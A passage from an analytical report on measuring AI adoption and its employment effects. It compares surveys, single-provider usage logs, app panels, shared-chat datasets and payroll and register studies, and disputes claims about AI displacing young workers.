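About half of US adults told Gottfried and colleagues that they never use chatbots, as did roughly three-quarters of those aged 65 and over. In the EU, Eurostat found that 64 per cent of people aged 16 to 24 had used generative AI in the previous three months, compared with 7 per cent of those aged 65 to 74. The share was 49 per cent among people with a high level of formal education and 22 per cent among those with little or none.

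Surveys can also show why people do not use AI, which logs cannot. In the Pew survey, six in ten non-users gave lack of interest as a major reason, and fewer than a third cited not knowing how. About seven in ten thought it unlikely that they would use a chatbot in the next year. Eurostat found that 64 per cent of non-users felt no need for the tools. Privacy was the main reason for only 7 per cent of European non-users but a common one among Americans. Pew let people name several reasons and Eurostat asked for the main one, so this gap may not reflect a real difference between Europeans and Americans.

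AI use differs as much between countries as between age groups. Eurostat's figures range from 18 per cent in Romania to 48 per cent in Denmark. Hartley and colleagues found that rates of use at work were below 25 per cent in Italy, Canada and Japan, and about 40 per cent or more in the United States, Ireland, the United Kingdom and Australia.

In January 2026 Anthropic reported from its own usage log that a country with 1 per cent higher income per person had about 0.7 per cent more Claude use per working-age person, and concluded that income explains uneven adoption well. *What does Anthropic's Latest Economic Index Data Really tell us?* (2026) disputes this. It splits the countries into three income bands and removes the Seychelles, whose extreme figure probably reflects people routing their traffic through servers there. Among the middle-income countries, income then accounts for only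 about 17 per cent of the variation in Claude use.

That statistic is weaker evidence than it seems, because countries within one band have similar incomes, so income is bound to explain less of the difference between them. The paper's simpler objection is better, that low Claude use may only mean that people use something else. In the Pew survey, 44 per cent of US adults used ChatGPT, and about one in ten or fewer used Claude. Eurostat, which asked about any generative AI tool, found 20 per cent use in Italy, 23 per cent in Bulgaria and 47 per cent in Estonia, although Italy is the richest of the three. Income may still matter across the whole world, but one product's logs are a poor way to test this.

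### Surveying a platform's own users

A survey of a developer's own users also leaves out people who do not use its AI. In April 2026, Anthropic invited a random sample of Claude users to take the Anthropic Economic Index Survey, and it linked their answers to as many as 20 of their sessions from mid-May to early June. It dropped anyone with fewer than five sessions in that period, because so few sessions would give a noisy picture of how the person uses Claude. That left about 9,700 respondents in its June 2026 report.

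Each of these steps moves the sample further from the general population. The invitations exclude non-users, and the five-session rule probably excludes people who tried Claude and lost interest. Computer and mathematical workers made up roughly 30 per cent of respondents, compared with 4 per cent of US employment, and managers made up 23 per cent, compared with 7 per cent. Only 12 per cent of respondents were women, which is not typical of AI users in general. Eurostat found that 35 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women in the EU had used generative AI. Anthropic says the survey does not represent the general population.

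The best-known result is that people who delegated more to AI, measured by the share of their sessions that Anthropic classed as automation, were more likely to expect AI to improve their pay, job security, chances of finding a new job, autonomy, human contact and sense of meaning at work over the next year.

Selection could produce this result even if delegation helped no one. People who handed their work to Claude and were disappointed have probably gone back to doing it themselves or stopped using Claude, and people whose jobs suffered may no longer have a reason to log in. Anthropic accepts that it cannot rule out selection. Its estimates hardly changed when it adjusted for how long people had used Claude, but that comparison included only people who were still using it.

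The pattern looks different among workers in general. Hartley and colleagues asked US workers how likely they were to lose their job to generative AI within two years. Those who used it at work put the chance at 25 per cent on average, and those who didn't put it at 18 per cent. Among users, each extra ten hours of use a week was associated with an estimate 3.2 percentage points higher, even within the same broad occupation and demographic group. Hours of use and willingness to delegate are different measures, so the findings do not directly contradict each other. But a developer with only its own survey would conclude that intensive users feel confident, and would have no non-users to compare them with.

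The survey is useful for questions about users. Respondents said AI could do a larger share of their work than Anthropic's logs show Claude doing in their occupations, which is a reason to be cautious about the logs.

### Where surveys go wrong

Population surveys have serious faults, including the use of opt-in panels. People who answer online questionnaires for money may well be more at ease with software than others of their age and education, and weighting the sample to match the Current Population Survey cannot correct for a trait that survey does not record. The best evidence for Bick and colleagues' estimates is that their earlier figures for ChatGPT use matched a Pew survey that sampled addresses at random and included people without internet access. Their May 2026 figure for use at work is 7 percentage points above Pew's from February. The gap could come from three months of growth,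 the older workers in Pew's sample and Pew's narrower question about chatbots, or it could come from the panel. Because people who do not use AI can join the Qualtrics panel, its error should still be far smaller than a log's.

People on paid panels may also answer without paying attention. Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026) describes a monthly tracker that began in October 2026. To catch inattentive respondents, Ipsos included a made-up AI service in the tracker's lists and removed anyone who claimed to use it.

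Even honest, attentive people may adjust their answers towards what seems acceptable, and Allen thinks the direction of this bias has probably changed. Soon after ChatGPT appeared, staff had reason to hide their use from employers worried about security, but managers now have reason to exaggerate it. That shift would appear in the data as growth in adoption.

People also use AI without knowing it. Bick and colleagues treat their rates of AI use as a lower bound because respondents may not think of automatic writing suggestions as generative AI. In the Pew survey, 60 per cent of adults said that they read the AI summaries at the top of search results, and another 10 per cent weren't sure. Half of adults use chatbots, so at least one in ten reads AI summaries but doesn't use chatbots.

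The survey samples become small when researchers divide them by occupation. Bick and colleagues report a rate for any occupation or task with at least 20 respondents. If half of a group of 20 use AI, the margin of error is about 22 points either way. They report that nobody who drives vehicles to or at work sites uses AI for that task, but if only 20 people answered, a true rate of up to 14 per cent could still produce that result. Small samples may also explain some of the odder results, such as the finding that 61 per cent of construction equipment operators use AI at work. The overall ranking of occupations is more stable, since their rates in one survey wave correlate at about 0.8 with their rates in the others.

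Surveying about 400 people per occupation would reduce the margin of error to 5 points, which would take 120,000 people for 300 occupations. Statistical offices already run surveys that large. According to Our World in Data (2026), the survey behind Eurostat's figures reached about 330,000 people in 2025, face to face, by telephone and online. It asked whether they had used generative AI, but not which work tasks they used it for.

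## How much do the findings depend on whose logs are used?

A provider's log leaves out the use of rivals' models and of open-weight models that people run privately. It also misses some use of the provider's own models, because some requests go through a cloud company that resells access, such as Amazon, and some business customers have contracts that bar the provider from keeping their requests.

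### How much each company misses

Use of rivals' models is the easiest to measure. In a March 2026 poll, Ipsos (2026) found that 50 per cent of US adults had used an AI service in the past week. Thirty-one per cent had used ChatGPT, 21 per cent Gemini, 11 per cent Microsoft Copilot and 3 per cent Claude. OpenAI's log could therefore cover about three in five weekly AI users, and Anthropic's about one in seventeen.

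Different products also have different users. According to Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026), adults under 30 are about three times as likely as those aged 65 and over to use ChatGPT, and ten times as likely to use Claude. EMARKETER's *Consumers’ preference for AI tools diversifies, shrinking ChatGPT’s lead* cites browsing data from the analytics firm Similarweb, in which ChatGPT's users lean towards retail and banking sites, Claude's towards education and employment sites, and Gemini's towards technology and gaming sites.

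The other kinds of missing use are much harder to measure, because surveys ask about products by name and people often don't know which model a product uses. In survey data from late 2024 that Yin and Ogut reproduce, 40 per cent of people who used AI at work said they used AI embedded in other software, and 12 per cent said they used Claude. Requests to the embedded AI may have gone directly to the company that made the model, or a cloud company may have handled them. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that publishes its models' weights, reached 1 per cent of adults in the Ipsos poll, but that figure covers only DeepSeek's own service and omits copies of its models that others run.

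In Google's study, Iscenko and colleagues could count paid API requests, including those from Google Cloud customers, but could not sort them by task. In the conversations they could classify, attempts to have AI do a whole task made up less than 10 per cent of non-routine cognitive work. They concluded that their data do not support claims that AI is about to automate white-collar work on a massive scale. Leaving out the API requests could affect that conclusion, because a firm that wanted to process invoices without staff would probably build the system on the paid API.

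Some findings are similar across different companies' logs. Google found that a country with 1 per cent higher income per person had 0.9 per cent more AI use. Anthropic's figure was similar, at 0.7 per cent.

People also divide their use between companies, though estimates of how many vary widely. The percentages for the named services in the Ipsos poll add up to at least 83, or about 1.7 services per weekly user. Pew asked which chatbots people ever use, and its figures work out at about 2.3 per user. But Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026) found that 86 per cent of American chatbot users used only one in the second quarter of 2026, 11 per cent used two and 3 per cent used three or more. Apptopia counted an app only if the person opened it at least five times in a month, and use was more spread out when it counted a single opening. It also tracks only phone apps, so someone with ChatGPT on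 her phone and Copilot on her office computer would count as using one. Most people probably have one main assistant and try others now and then, so an account's history often covers only part of its owner's AI use.

### One analysis, ten scores

Findings about jobs depend heavily on which log is used. Researchers use each occupation's conversations to score its exposure to AI, then test whether employment fell further in high-scoring occupations after ChatGPT appeared. Yin and Ogut repeated this analysis with scores from different sources.

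The mix of occupations in Anthropic's logs is very different from that of the US workforce. Computer and mathematical occupations make up 3.4 per cent of US employment, but in February 2026 they accounted for 32 per cent of consumer Claude conversations and 52 per cent of those on Anthropic's API, which Yin and Ogut call the enterprise channel. Food preparation workers make up 8.8 per cent of employment but accounted for 0.7 per cent of the consumer conversations.

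Five of the ten scores were plain conversation shares, three from successive releases of Claude.ai data and two from the API. Three were versions of a composite devised by Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic, which combines conversation shares with a separate rating of how well AI could do each task. The other two came from Microsoft's Copilot study. Yin and Ogut measured employment using 13.1 million records from the American Community Survey for 2015 to 2024. They compared each occupation's employment in 2023 and 2024 with its earlier level, and estimated how much worse the change was for occupations that scored one standard deviation higher.

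The estimated fall in employment was 0.14 percentage points with the published composite. Leaving aside two scores that Yin and Ogut had reweighted, the estimates ranged from 0.12 to 0.22 points, a factor of 1.9. Both extremes came from the same employment records and the same product, Claude.ai. The log from December 2024 gave 0.12 points and the log from February 2026 gave 0.22.

The comparison is slightly imperfect because the scores cover different sets of occupations, and the number of records behind an estimate therefore varies from 8.6 million to 12.3 million. A test narrowly failed to rule out that all ten employment estimates share one true value, but it did rule this out for wages and labour-force participation.

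### A model of the error

Yin and Ogut write an occupation's score as

score = ψ × true exposure + η + u

Here ψ is the occupation's share of the platform's conversations divided by its share of employment. For computer occupations on Claude.ai it is 32.3 / 3.4, or about 9.5, and for food preparation it is about 0.08. η is selection within an occupation, as when accountants use Claude for spreadsheets but not for client meetings, and u is random noise. Collecting more conversations reduces u but does not change ψ or η.

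Random noise in a score pulls the estimated effect towards zero. The error here is less predictable because ψ tends to be high in the occupations where AI is most useful. Let λ be the amount by which the score rises, on average, when true exposure rises by one unit, and let κ be the variance of true exposure divided by the variance of the part of the score unrelated to it. Then

estimated effect = true effect × λκ / (λ²κ + 1)

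If κ is 20, the regression's estimate is 167 per cent of the true effect when λ is 0.5, 95 per cent when λ is 1, and 49 per cent when λ is 2. Estimates from two platforms with different users can therefore differ.

That formula applies to raw scores, but Yin and Ogut standardise theirs, dividing each by its standard deviation so that they are comparable. This multiplies the estimate by the same standard deviation, and the formula reduces to

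estimated effect = effect of one standard deviation of true exposure × correlation between the score and true exposure

A correlation cannot exceed 1, so if the model holds, a standardised score can understate the effect of AI but can't exaggerate it, and it can reverse the sign only if the score falls as true exposure rises. Both points are problems for Yin and Ogut's interpretation of their results.

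### What the reweighting removes

To correct for the mix of occupations, Yin and Ogut divide each score by ψ. Statistical assistants, computer programmers and actuaries are among the most exposed occupations in the original composite, while customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers top the reweighted one. Reweighting shrinks the estimated fall in employment by 93 per cent, from 0.139 points to 0.010, which is no longer distinguishable from zero. For Copilot, whose users' occupations are closer to those of the workforce, the estimate shrinks by 42 per cent, from 0.191 to 0.110. Yin and Ogut treat the two composite estimates as the ends of a range that contains the true effect.

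That range holds only if selection within occupations distorts the estimate in the same direction as selection between them. Yin and Ogut say that researchers cannot verify this with current platform data, because that would require a representative record of how workers divide their time among tasks.

The correction also removes information about AI use along with the platform's peculiarities. If a score is simply an occupation's share of conversations, the correction turns it into the occupation's share of employment, which contains no information about AI. For computer occupations, dividing 32.3 per cent by 9.5 gives 3.4 per cent, their share of employment. Yin and Ogut acknowledge this. The composite score keeps its rating of what AI can do, but reweighting combines that rating with the size of the occupation. This helps to explain why cashiers rank so high, even though the number of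 cashiers doesn't affect how exposed each cashier's job is to AI.

Dividing by ψ also discards real information about how much each occupation uses AI. Programmers may be over-represented in Claude's log because they prefer Claude to its rivals, which is a quirk of the platform, or because they use AI more than cooks do, which an exposure score should reflect. Yin and Ogut found that ψ correlates at 0.25 to 0.39 with the rates of AI use that workers report in Bick and colleagues' survey.

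The formula for standardised scores also makes it hard to read the 93 per cent as the part of the original estimate that platform selection created. If the model holds, the drop from 0.139 to 0.010 means that the reweighted score has almost no correlation with true exposure, so the correction made the score worse. If the model fails, the most likely reason is its assumption that the score is unrelated to anything else that affected employment after 2022. That assumption is doubtful for a score so heavily weighted towards programmers, whose employers also faced higher interest rates in those years.

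### Negative estimates and opposite signs

Yin and Ogut report that all ten employment estimates are negative, and also that the consumer and enterprise channels give estimates with opposite signs. The two findings use different scores. The API log gives a negative estimate when the score is a plain conversation share, and a positive one when the same log is used in the composite score. The table shows the estimates from the February 2026 logs, in percentage points of employment, with and without the pandemic years.

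| Log | Plain share, all years | Plain share, without 2020–21 | Composite, all years | Composite, without 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai (consumer) | −0.222 | −0.162 | −0.076 | +0.069 |
| API (enterprise) | −0.152 | −0.061 | +0.055 | +0.025 |

None of the positive API estimates differs significantly from zero, so chance could account for the opposite signs. Yin and Ogut attribute them to the API's heavier concentration in highly exposed occupations, but under their own model a score based on such concentrated usage should still rise with true exposure, so the estimate should keep its sign. The pattern also does not hold when they leave out 2020 and 2021. For February 2026 both estimates are then positive, and for the two earlier releases the consumer estimate is positive and the API estimate negative, all of them indistinguishable from zero. Leaving out those years also reduces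 the published composite's estimate from 0.139 to 0.003.

This kind of analysis also requires that employment in high- and low-scoring occupations moved in parallel before ChatGPT's release. Yin and Ogut report in one place that all seven scores pass this test and in another that six of the ten fail it. We therefore learn little from these estimates about how many jobs AI has eliminated. But the instability of the estimates is good evidence for the paper's central claim that a score from one platform's log is not a fixed property of an occupation.

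Another of their exercises replaces past employment with the government's forecasts of job growth from 2024 to 2034. With the published composite, one standard deviation more exposure goes with 0.70 points less growth over the decade, or 0.38 points less after reweighting. A score from Copilot gives 1.50 points less, and one from ChatGPT, for which only broad occupational groups are available, gives 1.74 points more. A score built from workers' own reports of using AI gives 1.67 points more, so the government expects faster growth in occupations where workers report more AI use. These forecasts can't show whether AI caused anything, but the direction of the relationship differs between logs, and a reader who saw only one log would not know that.

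Yin and Ogut imagine a government dividing a $10 billion retraining fund among occupations. If it did so in proportion to Claude.ai conversations, computer and mathematical occupations would receive about $3.2 billion and transport workers about $20 million. In proportion to employment, they would receive about $340 million and $890 million. Compared with the employment rule, the conversation rule shifts $3.87 billion, or 39 per cent of the fund, to occupations with above-median wages where more than 60 per cent of workers have a degree. This is a fair warning against using a log to allocate money, but headcount contains no information about AI, and few governments would use it to design an AI retraining fund. The 39 per cent measures how far Claude's users differ from the workforce. Compared with a sensible allocation, the share misdirected by the conversation rule might be much larger or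 smaller.

### Why trends in one log mislead

People move between providers when prices change, when a rival launches a better product or when an employer bans one, so the bias in one log is seldom constant. (Abusers whom a provider has banned can move in the same way.)

Suppose provider A has 1,000 users, 300 of them programmers, and provider B has 100 programmers among its users. B launches a coding tool that attracts 150 of A's programmers and another 50 who had never used AI. If everyone chats equally often, programming falls from 30 per cent of A's conversations to about 18 per cent, although the number of programmers using AI has risen from 400 to 450.

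Apptopia estimates that the number of Americans using the app for Grok, xAI's chatbot, each day fell by 28 per cent between April and June 2026. Meanwhile, Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* reports that the share of US adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8 per cent in March to 19 per cent in August. Anyone relying only on xAI's log would have seen AI use falling quickly.

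A company's market share can also mislead. *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) reported the drop while ChatGPT still had more than a billion monthly users. Figures from the analytics firm Sensor Tower, cited in PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits*, put ChatGPT's share of global users at 46.4 per cent at the end of May, Gemini's at 27.7 and Claude's at 10.3. In June, Apptopia found the reverse in the United States. ChatGPT's share of daily app users rose for the first time in eleven months although its number of daily users fell by 1.7 per cent, so its rivals together must have lost proportionally more.

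Growth at a small provider is just as ambiguous. Epoch AI found that 3.0 per cent of US adults used Claude weekly in early March 2026 and 4.3 per cent in early April, a rise that was barely statistically significant. Anthropic's log would show about 40 per cent more American users in a month, but not whether the additional users were new to AI or had come from ChatGPT.

Evidence is mixed on which of these is more common. Apptopia compared the time people spent in their existing chatbot app in the 30 days before and after they downloaded a rival's. ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude spent 13.5 per cent less time in ChatGPT. In the three other pairings, people spent more time in the app they already had. That result may make the existing apps look better at keeping users than they are, because people probably try a second chatbot when they are using AI more in general. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand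 for LLMs*, found a similar mixture in software developers' choices of model: some new releases mainly brought in new users, and others mainly took them from competing models. Most of the initial uptake was over within weeks, so a one-week log sample may fall at the peak of a launch.

Switching between releases also changes the estimated effect of AI on jobs. Between December 2024 and February 2026, 42 per cent of occupations moved to a different quarter of Yin and Ogut's exposure ranking, even though all the data came from Claude.ai. The estimated fall in employment nearly doubled over that period when they used plain conversation shares, but shrank from 0.11 points to 0.08 when they used the composite. Adjusting for the mix of occupations removed about half of the composite's variation between releases. The rest probably comes from changes in how people within each occupation use Claude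 and from errors in classifying that use.

### Sources that look across providers

Yin and Ogut show that averaging logs across companies reduces the bias when platforms favour different occupations, because one platform's surplus of programmers offsets another's shortage. Averaging cannot remove a bias that the platforms share, and all the logs Yin and Ogut examined under-represent construction and transport. Outsiders who can't wait for companies to cooperate can use several other sources, but each has its own gaps.

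Model-routing services give software developers a single connection to many companies' models. *ContinuityBench* (2026) describes OpenRouter, a commercial service that can choose a provider for each request by cost, speed and availability, and LiteLLM, open-source software that connects to more than 100 providers. OpenRouter's records, which Fradkin used, show almost in real time when developers switch models. They leave out people who use chatbots directly and companies that buy from a single provider. LiteLLM's users can run the software themselves, so there may be no central record of their use. Some of the switching in such data also reflects automatic routing rather than a customer's choice. *vLLM Semantic Router* (2026) groups OpenRouter with Amazon's Bedrock and Microsoft's Azure AI Studio, which also offer several companies' models. Records from Bedrock and Azure AI Studio could show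 some of the resold use that model developers miss, but only for each cloud company's own customers.

Panels of phones and web browsers, such as those of Apptopia, Sensor Tower and Similarweb, cover ordinary consumers much better. They can follow the same person from one chatbot to another, which no provider can do. But they count visits and minutes and don't record what people asked. A phone panel misses AI that people use on an office computer, and neither phone nor browser panels capture requests that one program sends to another. Their estimates can also be hard to check. Sensor Tower estimates that Claude has a tenth of global users, but Claude made up about 4 per cent of the uses that Ipsos recorded in the United States in March. Differences in country and date may explain some of that gap, but the firms sell their estimates and reveal little about how they make them, so outsiders can't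 easily find out what explains the rest.

Surveys avoid most of these problems, but their samples are small. If 3 per cent of the roughly 2,000 US adults in Epoch AI's monthly poll use Claude, the poll includes about 60 Claude users, too few to break down by occupation.

To study the content of conversations across providers, researchers depend on chats that users agree to share. Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *SHARECHAT*, describe several such collections. WildChat gathered 3.2 million conversations by offering free access to ChatGPT to people who consented to share their logs. LMSYS-Chat-1M recorded a million conversations with 25 models on one research website. A browser plugin called ShareLM lets people donate their chats. These collections leave out people who would not agree to share, and probably most confidential work. Yan and colleagues add that people may behave differently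 when they know researchers are watching, and that a plain research website lacks the features that distinguish one product from another.

Yan and colleagues built their own dataset, ShareChat, to avoid both problems. When users of a chatbot publish a conversation, the service creates a public link. Yan and colleagues searched the Internet Archive for these links and recovered 142,808 conversations with five chatbots from April 2023 to October 2025. The conversations average 4.6 turns, compared with 1.6 in WildChat, and users wrote them without researchers in mind. Users wanted different things from different products. 63 per cent of requests to Perplexity, an AI search engine, were for information, compared with 34 per cent of requests to ChatGPT.

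In ShareChat, selection happens later, when someone decides to publish a chat and the archive happens to save the link. People seldom publish dull or embarrassing conversations, which may be why OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 2.9 per cent of user messages in ShareChat, compared with 6 per cent in WildChat. The owner of the tile shop would have no reason to publish her payment reminder. The number of conversations with each product also doesn't match how many people use it. ShareChat has almost twice as many conversations with Grok as with Gemini, although four times as many Americans reported using Gemini in the Ipsos poll. ChatGPT accounts for 72 per cent of the conversations, while only 946 are with Claude, spread over as much as two and a half years. Researchers can use ShareChat to compare how these products answer a request, but its mix of topics reflects the chats that people wanted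 others to see.

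## Can a log show that a worker was displaced or never hired?

Usage logs do not record job losses. Suppose an online furniture shop employs ten people to answer about 400 customer messages a day. It builds an automated support system on an AI company's API, and the system answers 280 of them. The shop keeps four people to answer the 120 hardest messages and lays off the other six. The four who stay each ask a chat assistant for help about five times a day.

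The AI company's log gains 280 API requests and 20 chats a day. A classifier would probably label the requests as automation and most of the chats as augmentation. The chats come from four people who seem to be getting help with their jobs. The API requests come from a program and aren't linked to any worker. A study that leaves out API traffic, as Handa and colleagues' did, would include only the four people's chats. The six who left have no entries. If they had accounts, those accounts become inactive, which also happens when people switch to a rival product or go on holiday.

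Two other shops could produce the same log. A shoe shop keeps all ten of its support staff, four of whom use the assistant, and uses the system for 280 messages that used to arrive at night and go unanswered. A bicycle shop has four support staff and fast-growing sales. It would have advertised six more jobs, but it buys the system instead.

| Shop | Support staff before | Support staff after | Added to the log each day | Change in the payroll |
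|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furniture | 10 | 4 | 280 API requests, 20 chats | Six people leave |
| Shoes | 10 | 10 | 280 API requests, 20 chats | None |
| Bicycles | 4 | 4, instead of 10 | 280 API requests, 20 chats | None |

Payroll records would distinguish the furniture shop from the other two, but not the shoe shop from the bicycle shop, since nobody joined or left either. To detect the six jobs that the bicycle shop never advertised, a researcher has to estimate how many people it would have employed without AI. Most studies do this by comparing occupations whose work AI can do with those whose work it can't.

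### Joining the log to labour statistics

In March 2026 two Anthropic economists, Massenkoff and McCrory, made such a comparison using the company's logs. Their score, "observed exposure", is the composite that Yin and Ogut later tested. It starts from a 2023 rating of every O*NET task by Eloundou and colleagues, who gave a task 1 if a language model alone could double the speed of the work, 0.5 if the model would need additional software, and 0 otherwise. Massenkoff and McCrory count a feasible task as covered if it has enough work-related traffic on Claude. They give full weight to fully automated use and half weight to augmentation, then average across an occupation's tasks, weighting each by the time it takes.

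A support worker might spend half the day on routine questions that Claude answers automatically, a fifth on refund letters that Claude helps to draft, and the rest on phone calls with angry customers, for which there is no Claude traffic. That worker's score would be 0.5 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0, or 60 per cent. In the real data, computer programmers score highest, at 75 per cent, followed by customer service representatives, and data entry keyers score 67 per cent. Three workers in ten, including cooks and bartenders, score zero because Claude's traffic for their tasks fell below the minimum. Language models could in theory speed up 94 per cent of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations, but Claude's traffic covers only 33 per cent.

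Massenkoff and McCrory use the log only to rank occupations. They take the outcomes from the Current Population Survey, a monthly government survey of households. An advantage of this design is that the survey can include people who have never used Claude. Unemployed respondents also report their previous job, so the six people from the furniture shop could appear in it as unemployed customer service representatives.

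They compared the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30 per cent whose exposure score was zero. The gap in unemployment between the two groups has risen slightly since ChatGPT's release, but the rise is indistinguishable from zero. They estimate that their test would detect a change of about one percentage point. A quarter of the US workforce is roughly 40 million people, so the test could miss a few hundred thousand additional unemployed workers, but it would detect a doubling of unemployment among exposed workers from 3 to 6 per cent. McCrory still saw no significant effect on the US labour market in July, according to Fortune (2026).

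Unemployment among exposed workers aged 22 to 25 was flat too, but that figure can miss graduates. Someone who has never had a job has no previous occupation to report, and may go back to university instead of looking for work. So Massenkoff and McCrory also counted job starts, which they could do because the survey interviews the same people in successive months. Young people kept entering unexposed occupations at a rate of about 2 per cent a month, while their rate of entry into the most exposed ones fell by about half a percentage point. Relative to unexposed jobs, the rate of entry into exposed jobs averaged 14 per cent lower in the period since ChatGPT's release than in 2022. There was no such fall among workers over 25.

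The 14 per cent is only just statistically significant, and it was one of several outcomes they examined, so it is weak evidence alone. Massenkoff and McCrory add that the missing recruits may have stayed in their old jobs, found different ones or gone back to studying, and that surveys record job changes less reliably than employment. (TechInformed reports that Anthropic corrected the chart of job starts on 8 March, because its labels were the wrong way round.)

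Gaps in the log also carry over into the ranking. If most shops bought support systems built on a rival's model, customer service would score low however many people lost their jobs. Occupations that use other companies' AI may be in the zero group, which would weaken the contrast between the groups. The groups also differ in pay and education. The exposed workers earned 47 per cent more on average before ChatGPT's release, and 17.4 per cent of them had graduate degrees, compared with 4.5 per cent of the unexposed.

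### Young workers in US payrolls

Payroll records cover far more people than a household survey, so researchers can study small groups such as workers in their early twenties. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from ADP, which runs payroll for more than 26 million US workers. Their sample follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026 and includes between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees. They matched job titles to occupations and sorted these into five groups by Eloundou and colleagues' rating.

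They found no widespread displacement. Employment in the sample rose by about 6 per cent between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

After November 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. The exposed occupations therefore had about 89 young workers for every 100 they started with, 19 per cent fewer than the 110 they would have had if they had grown as fast as the others. The same calculation with data to July 2025 gave 15 per cent. Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap.

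The 19 per cent figure is a relative shortfall, not a count of jobs that AI destroyed. Nearly half of the 21-point difference comes from growth in the less exposed occupations. A graduate who gives up on programming and takes a warehouse job widens the gap twice, because the exposed group loses a worker and the other group gains one. Total employment in this age group fell by only 1.9 per cent.

Payrolls also show that the gap came from hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured how often firms hired young workers and how often young workers left. Since 2022, departures have fallen at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed, whereas a wave of dismissals would have raised them. The young support workers are missing mainly because firms, like the invented bicycle shop, did not hire them.

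### Registers in Denmark and Sweden

None of the US studies above observed which employers use AI, but Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) did in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, with help from Statistics Denmark. They invited 115,000 workers in 11 highly exposed occupations, such as software development, customer support and accounting, to each of two surveys. In the late 2024 survey, 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces answered questions about their own chatbot use and their employer's policy. The agency could then match every respondent to government registers of monthly earnings, hours and occupation.

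Humlum and Vestergaard compared people who used chatbots with similar people who didn't, before and after chatbots arrived. They found no difference in earnings or recorded hours by December 2024, and could rule out an average effect larger than 2 per cent. Chatbot users were somewhat more likely to have changed occupation. Those who did saw their earnings grow 12 percentage points faster than other workers', but they were too few to change the average.

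The comparison between workplaces matters more for hiring, because a survey of people in jobs cannot include people who were never hired. Humlum and Vestergaard found the same decline in early-career employment in exposed occupations as in the United States. But trends in hiring, departures and total employment did not differ between workplaces that encouraged chatbot use and those that did not, even among young workers. If AI had caused the decline by letting employers do without juniors, the decline should have been larger at the workplaces that encouraged its use.

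This is the best evidence against blaming AI, but it has limits. About 40 per cent of workers had used a chatbot at work even where the employer did nothing to promote it, so workplaces differed only in their degree of adoption. Employers that have not adopted AI may also stop recruiting because they expect it to do the work later, or because they are losing customers to a competitor that uses it. The data end in December 2024, before the spread of the agents that Anthropic's own researchers now regard as central to the use of AI.

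*Same Storm, Different Boats* (Lodefalk, Löthman and colleagues, 2026) uses the monthly declarations that Swedish employers make to the tax authority, which cover everyone in employment. It compares occupations within the same employer in the same month, so a company-wide hiring freeze caused by poor sales affects all of them and cancels out. By the first half of 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed quarter of occupations was 5.5 per cent lower relative to the other occupations, while employment of workers over 50 was 1.3 per cent higher. The fall is recent, as the average since ChatGPT's release is only about 1 per cent.

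In a ProMarket article, Lodefalk and colleagues reported that the adjustment came almost entirely through reduced hiring. The change in departures was only about a quarter as large as the change in hires. The registers record who joins and leaves an employer's payroll, but not whether someone who left was dismissed, resigned or moved to another firm. The finding is therefore good evidence that fewer young people are starting in these jobs, but only indirect evidence that employers are not dismissing them.

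The reported margin of error for the Swedish effect is less than a percentage point, but the size of the effect is less certain than that. The register that supplies workers' occupations ends in 2023, and Lodefalk and colleagues acknowledge that part of the steep decline their descriptive chart shows from 2024 onward comes from workers they could no longer match to an occupation. This problem should be worst for people starting their first job. The comparison within employers corrects for it only if the matching fails equally often in exposed and unexposed jobs. Kauhanen and Rouvinen used nearly the same design on Finnish data and found no decline among young workers. Lodefalk and colleagues reweighted their sample to match Finland's mix of industries and occupations, but the Swedish decline hardly changed, so the disagreement remains unexplained.

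### The dispute over causes

Few researchers dispute that young workers in exposed occupations have fallen behind in the ADP data. Researchers disagree about whether AI caused this, because several other things happened at about the same time. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators, not causal estimates.

Rising interest rates are the most obvious alternative explanation. The US Federal Reserve began raising them in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released, and expensive borrowing discourages hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues replied that the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have low AI exposure. When they adjusted for this sensitivity, the estimated gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations remained at 18 percentage points. The gap also kept widening after rates stabilised and began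 to fall. But their measure of sensitivity uses data from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may not capture how the 2022 increases affected office work.

Sweden's central bank first raised interest rates seven months before ChatGPT's release, so the timing of a fall in job postings can help show which of the two caused it. Lodefalk and colleagues studied 4.6 million Swedish job advertisements and found that postings for exposed occupations fell by about 12 per cent relative to other occupations after the rate rise. The further fall of about 6 per cent after ChatGPT's release could have been chance. This suggests that interest rates caused the general decline in vacancies. However, when they replaced their exposure score with Eloundou and colleagues' rating, the fall after the rate rise became small and insignificant, and the fall after ChatGPT's release rose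 to about 9 per cent. The result of the timing test therefore depends on which exposure score is used.

Young programmers may also have suffered because technology firms hired large numbers of staff during the pandemic and then cut back. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, reports that some employers who blame AI for layoffs appear to be correcting pandemic hiring or freeing up cash to invest in AI. This is a good reason to distrust company announcements, but over-hiring does not explain the payroll data well. The gap hardly changed when Brynjolfsson and colleagues removed computer occupations, and it shrank only slightly when they removed technology firms.

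Trends that began before ChatGPT are harder to dismiss. Employment of young workers in exposed occupations surged relative to other occupations during the pandemic, peaked in mid-2020 about 13 points above its earlier relative level, and has since fallen by about 30 points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that by November 2022 it had returned to its level of 2018 and 2019. If the decline had been only the end of a pandemic boom, it should have stopped there, but it continued for another 17 points. Their argument addresses the boom, but the decline was already two years old by November 2022, and whatever caused it may have continued.

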